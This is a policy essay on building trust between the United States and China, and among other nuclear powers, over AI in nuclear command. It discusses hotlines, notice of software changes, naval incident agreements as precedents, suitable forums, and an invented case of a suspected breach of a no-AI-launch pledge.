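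Exchanging test results is harder. In *MAD problem*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to separate from information that helps to develop AI. The suggested solution is for both countries to agree on how to test models but keep the results to themselves. For instance, they might agree to test every warning program with 50 false missiles and an empty radar feed. Each side would then know that the other's testers understood this failure, but not whether the software had passed. As a precedent, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear use, since better Soviet safeguards also made the United States safer.

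If a state gave notice of major changes to its warning systems, a rival would have an innocent explanation for odd behaviour. The state might announce that it will replace its missile-warning software in the spring and that some radars will go off the air. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The notice has to reach the people watching the screens. Norway told Russia about its scientific rocket weeks before the 1995 scare, but the message never got to the radar crews. A precise date would tell an enemy when the system was weakest, so a state would probably give a window of several weeks.

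Published summaries of fail-safe reviews would show that someone had looked for faults. A policy brief by Julia Berghofer, listed in the European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction*, proposes that nuclear-weapon states be more open about such reviews and describes how France and Britain could start, alone or together. A useful summary would state how many AI tools the reviewers found, whether they tested officers with planted errors, and how many of their recommendations the government had carried out. A government could invent all of this, but a summary that lists two problems is more believable than one that lists none, because admitting problems is embarrassing for the government.

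Joint exercises on false alarms would reveal the most about how people respond. Officers from both sides could work through an invented alarm with invented equipment, and each would see how long the other took to check it and whom they called. A similar arrangement worked at the end of 1999, when the Russian and American governments worried that the date change would cause computer faults. Russian officers joined American officers at a base in Colorado to watch American missile-warning data for several weeks, and nobody had to inspect a Russian computer. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

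### Rules that worked without inspectors

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 banned the most dangerous practices. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from mock attacks. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. The agreement set no minimum distance and did not provide for inspectors aboard ships. Naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. By most accounts, serious incidents became much rarer.

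The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covered four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, harmful use of lasers, obstruction in agreed caution areas, and harmful interference with command and control networks. Soldiers who detected such interference could tell nearby forces from the other side if they thought those forces were causing it. If the other side found that it was responsible, it had to stop the interference quickly.

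Neither agreement needed inspectors, because the injured party was there when someone broke the rule. A captain could photograph a destroyer cutting across the bow and present the picture at the annual meeting. The captain could also retaliate in kind the next day, so both navies had a reason to follow the rules.

An AI tool in a command bunker has no such witness. The rival would notice a breach only through its effects, and the first effect might be a launch. The comparison fails for most of the red lines in nuclear command, including those on launch circuits and advice. It works better for red lines on what one state does to another's forces, such as jamming a warning satellite or sending uncrewed vehicles after missile submarines. A clause modelled on the 1989 agreement could read: "Neither side will alter data in the other's missile-warning systems. Either may ask the other to check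 whether its own forces are doing so, and the other will answer within an hour."

Even this would be harder to apply than the naval rules. A warship flies a flag, but an intruder in a computer network may take weeks to identify and may be working for a third country. Governments could also disagree about where the rule applies. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The 1972 agreement covered the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about what the Americans were entitled to do closer to shore. A similar disagreement could arise over a satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, unless the clause names it.

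### What Washington and Beijing have set up

China and the United States held official talks on AI in May 2024, then held none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The first session was held in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

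After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Each describes the channel in one sentence that does not mention nuclear weapons.

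The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary listed neither subject. A day before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had published who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. In his account of the summit, Bessent said that humans should be involved in major military actions but gave none of these details.

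The link to the trade talks gives the dialogue senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it, and trade officials can't say what a missile brigade's software does. Neither government has said whether anyone from its nuclear command will take part.

A hotline also does little if nobody answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) notes that China did not take an American crisis call in February 2023 about a Chinese balloon over the United States. India and Pakistan have had military hotlines for decades, but when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, India took two days to admit the mistake publicly, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

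Regular use of a communication channel may help. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, as a model with limitations. The centres operate around the clock and pass on routine notices, such as those about missile tests, so staff know the line works before a crisis starts. An AI channel could carry notices of changes to warning software in the same way.

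Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use a different model, the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. Such talks are still fragile. China cancelled them in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

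The two sides also need to agree on what the channel is for. Lawfare gives the example of an American drone in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm. The United States would then want to tell China that the drone's actions were unintended. An alert about a fault in warning software would be much harder to send, because it would reveal a weakness in the nuclear forces. The channel will probably be most useful for accidents that the other side has already seen.

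### Three proposals from 2026

Current proposals differ mainly in how much they require of the two governments, and Lonergan's requires the least. The proposed dialogue and channel include no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power, so Lonergan would judge them by whether they reduce misunderstanding. A channel that cleared up one false suspicion would meet that standard.

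Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) is more ambitious because it concerns which uses of AI are acceptable at all. It has one author writing from an American perspective and one from a Chinese perspective. The same month, Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, described the danger that such rules would address, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the other government has minutes to decide what has happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists three proposals for this problem: a red line around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. The hotline would fit Lonergan's approach, while the other two would restrict what states do.

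Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find measures that China, the United States and other nuclear powers might accept. It has not yet proposed specific measures, but it makes a useful case for trying. Concern about AI has created momentum that ordinary nuclear diplomacy lacks, so nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on it. The centre also thinks people overstate the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements, since armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Companies developed much of the technology, so some testing standards are already public and governments can refer to them without revealing secrets.

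The point about slow absorption is persuasive for warning computers and launch equipment, which engineers have to certify, but much weaker for advice, because an officer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. An agreement that listed today's approved tools could therefore be out of date within months.

China may also wonder what it gains. *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (The Diplomat, 2024) argues that when Washington asked Beijing to declare that humans would stay in control, it offered little in return because it had already made that declaration itself. Former US officials have meanwhile defended AI talks by arguing that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade Congress, but it is unlikely to persuade the Chinese military to attend.

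Xiao, who helps to run Tsinghua's side of the unofficial dialogue, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any confidence-building between the two countries requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. In that dilemma, each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other. It is safer to read this as a call for early measures that give neither side a military advantage than as a demand that distrust end first, since then no measure could begin. A glossary easily meets that condition, but notice of software changes meets it only if both sides give notice.

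### Which forum suits which measure

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states usually make joint promises at the NPT review conference. The 2026 conference ended in May without a consensus document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The next one is about five years away, so drafters will have to divide the work among other forums, none of which suits every measure.

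| Forum | Suitable measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | Incident channel, notice of changes, joint exercises, questions about a suspected breach | A quarrel on another subject can stop them |
| The P5 | Glossary, exchange of doctrine, summaries of fail-safe reviews | Leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan |
| REAIM summits | Testing standards and training practice | China attended in 2024 but did not endorse the text |
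| UN General Assembly | Public reports on national policy, views of states without nuclear weapons | No nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23 |

Sensitive subjects belong in bilateral talks, partly because of China's preferences. In the Institute for Security and Technology interview, an analyst named Zhao says China has so far preferred bilateral channels for private, substantive exchanges and multilateral forums for publicity. If asked about a missile brigade's software, China would probably give a prepared speech at the UN but might answer in a private bilateral meeting.

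The P5 are well placed to write a glossary because they published one of nuclear terms in 2015, with China leading the work, and could add a chapter on AI. Breaking Defense (2025) suggests that Trump and Xi could extend their countries' 2024 commitment to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it. Britain and France have already made a broader commitment, so Russia, India and Pakistan are the states worth trying to bring in. India and Pakistan might do better with a bilateral agreement, since they already notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

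The UN is too public a place to discuss technical detail, but it is the only one of these forums where every state can ask the nuclear powers what they have done. A one-page annual report from each nuclear power to the General Assembly on its policy would reveal little that an enemy could use, and a missing report would be obvious.

### A suspected breach

In an invented case, Country A and Country B have promised each other that no AI system will order a nuclear launch. Country A intercepts a maintenance order from Country B that mentions a "planning assistant" with a data connection to three missile brigades. The summary that reaches Country A's president describes the assistant as "AI linked to launch units".

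The analysts should start with their own report, because the summary is more alarming than the intercept. They should ask:

- Which words come from the intercept, and which did an analyst or an AI tool add?
- Does data flow from the brigades to the software, from the software to the brigades, or both ways?
- Can the software send an order, and would a crew still need codes from a person to act on it?
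- Do the brigades have only nuclear missiles, or conventional ones as well?
- Would the connection break the promise as written, or only what Country A thought the promise meant?
- Could Country B have wanted Country A to find the order, perhaps to make a nuclear threat more believable?

They should then test each innocent explanation as seriously as the guilty one.

| Explanation | What analysts would expect to find |
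|---|---|
| The software schedules repairs and fuel | Connections to depots and workshops, and data coming mainly from the brigades |
| It plans conventional strikes | The same software in units without nuclear weapons |
| It is a trial during an exercise | A start and end date, and a connection that later disappears |
| It recommends nuclear targets to human planners | New training for planners, but no change in how crews receive orders |
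| It can order a launch | Changes to launch terminals, codes or crew procedures |
| Country B planted the story | Several convenient leaks at once, with few signs of work on the ground |

The situation in the fourth explanation would be dangerous but wouldn't break a promise that covers only launch orders, so Country B could truthfully deny an accusation of cheating.

One report proves little. Suppose officials had put the chance that Country B had automated its launches at 5 percent, and suppose such an intercept is six times as likely to appear if it had as if it had not. The odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24 percent. A second report of the same strength from an independent source would raise the probability to 65 percent, but three agencies repeating the first intercept would leave it at 24 percent.

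If there are signs that an order might go out by mistake, such as crews preparing missiles for no apparent reason, Country A should ask through the incident channel at once. Otherwise the next regular meeting is better, because an urgent call about an old maintenance order could itself cause alarm. The published description of the US-China channel doesn't make clear whether a suspected breach would count as an "incident".

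The question should protect the source and avoid an accusation. Country A could say, "Some of our missile units send maintenance data to planning software, which cannot send them orders. Do you have similar connections, and could any of them carry an order?" This doesn't mention the intercept or the three brigades. Country A also answers the question about its own forces first, and that answer must be true.

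If Country B replies that it keeps its weapons "under human control", it only repeats its promise. A specific reply is more useful, even if it may be false, because it gives Country A something to check. If Country B says that the software handles spare parts, for example, Country A can watch whether supply depots use it too. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a government may ignore a call because it is guilty, angry or still looking for someone who knows the answer.

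Officials in Country A may want to connect their own AI to their launch units to avoid falling behind. With one intercept, there is a 76 percent chance that they would be copying a connection that doesn't exist. The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when fear of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles helped drive a large American build-up. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

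Even if the report were true, it would be a mistake for Country A to build its own automated launch system in response. That system would not stop a faulty launch by Country B's, and it would add a new way for Country A to start a war by accident. Country B would also eventually detect the change and treat it as proof that it had been right. Country A could instead make its forces harder to destroy, so that it could wait out a doubtful warning. If stronger evidence appeared, it could raise the matter between leaders, inform allies, suspend an exchange that Country B values and finally make the charge public. It could reverse every step except the last if the explanation turned out to be innocent.

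### Whether unverifiable promises are worth having

The case against such promises is that only honest states keep them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had already ended its own programme and didn't learn the scale of the Soviet one for many years. A pledge on AI in nuclear command could give leaders the same false confidence in a rival, and they might neglect their own safeguards.

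A closer precedent is the American and Russian agreement of January 1994 to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other. This was also a promise about computer settings that outsiders could not check, and either side could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement did almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, but it may have improved safety, because an American missile launched by accident would have headed for the open ocean.

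The biological weapons case is a poor guide to a launch ban, because an unreliable launch system mostly endangers its owner. It is more relevant to limits on AI that hunts submarines, where false confidence that a rival is complying would be a serious danger.

A promise can also change what happens inside a government. An officer can cite it when objecting to a new connection, a legislator can ask which budget pays for keeping the promise, and instructors can teach crews to report an order without human codes as a fault. CNAS (2026), a US defence think tank, expects talks at best to keep AI from setting off crises and to help leaders stop a slide into conflict, which it considers "no small feat". There is little direct evidence that declarations on AI and nuclear weapons have had effects of this kind, and the public US rule behind one of them has apparently lapsed. The effects should be strongest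 where officers and legislators can safely object, and close to zero in North Korea.

A government can strengthen its promise by publishing the domestic order that carries it out and the name of the office responsible. Other states still couldn't check the software, but they could see if the order disappeared and ask why through the incident channel. Those states should keep their own safeguards, since separate radar reports and forces that can survive an attack protect a country even if its rival is lying.
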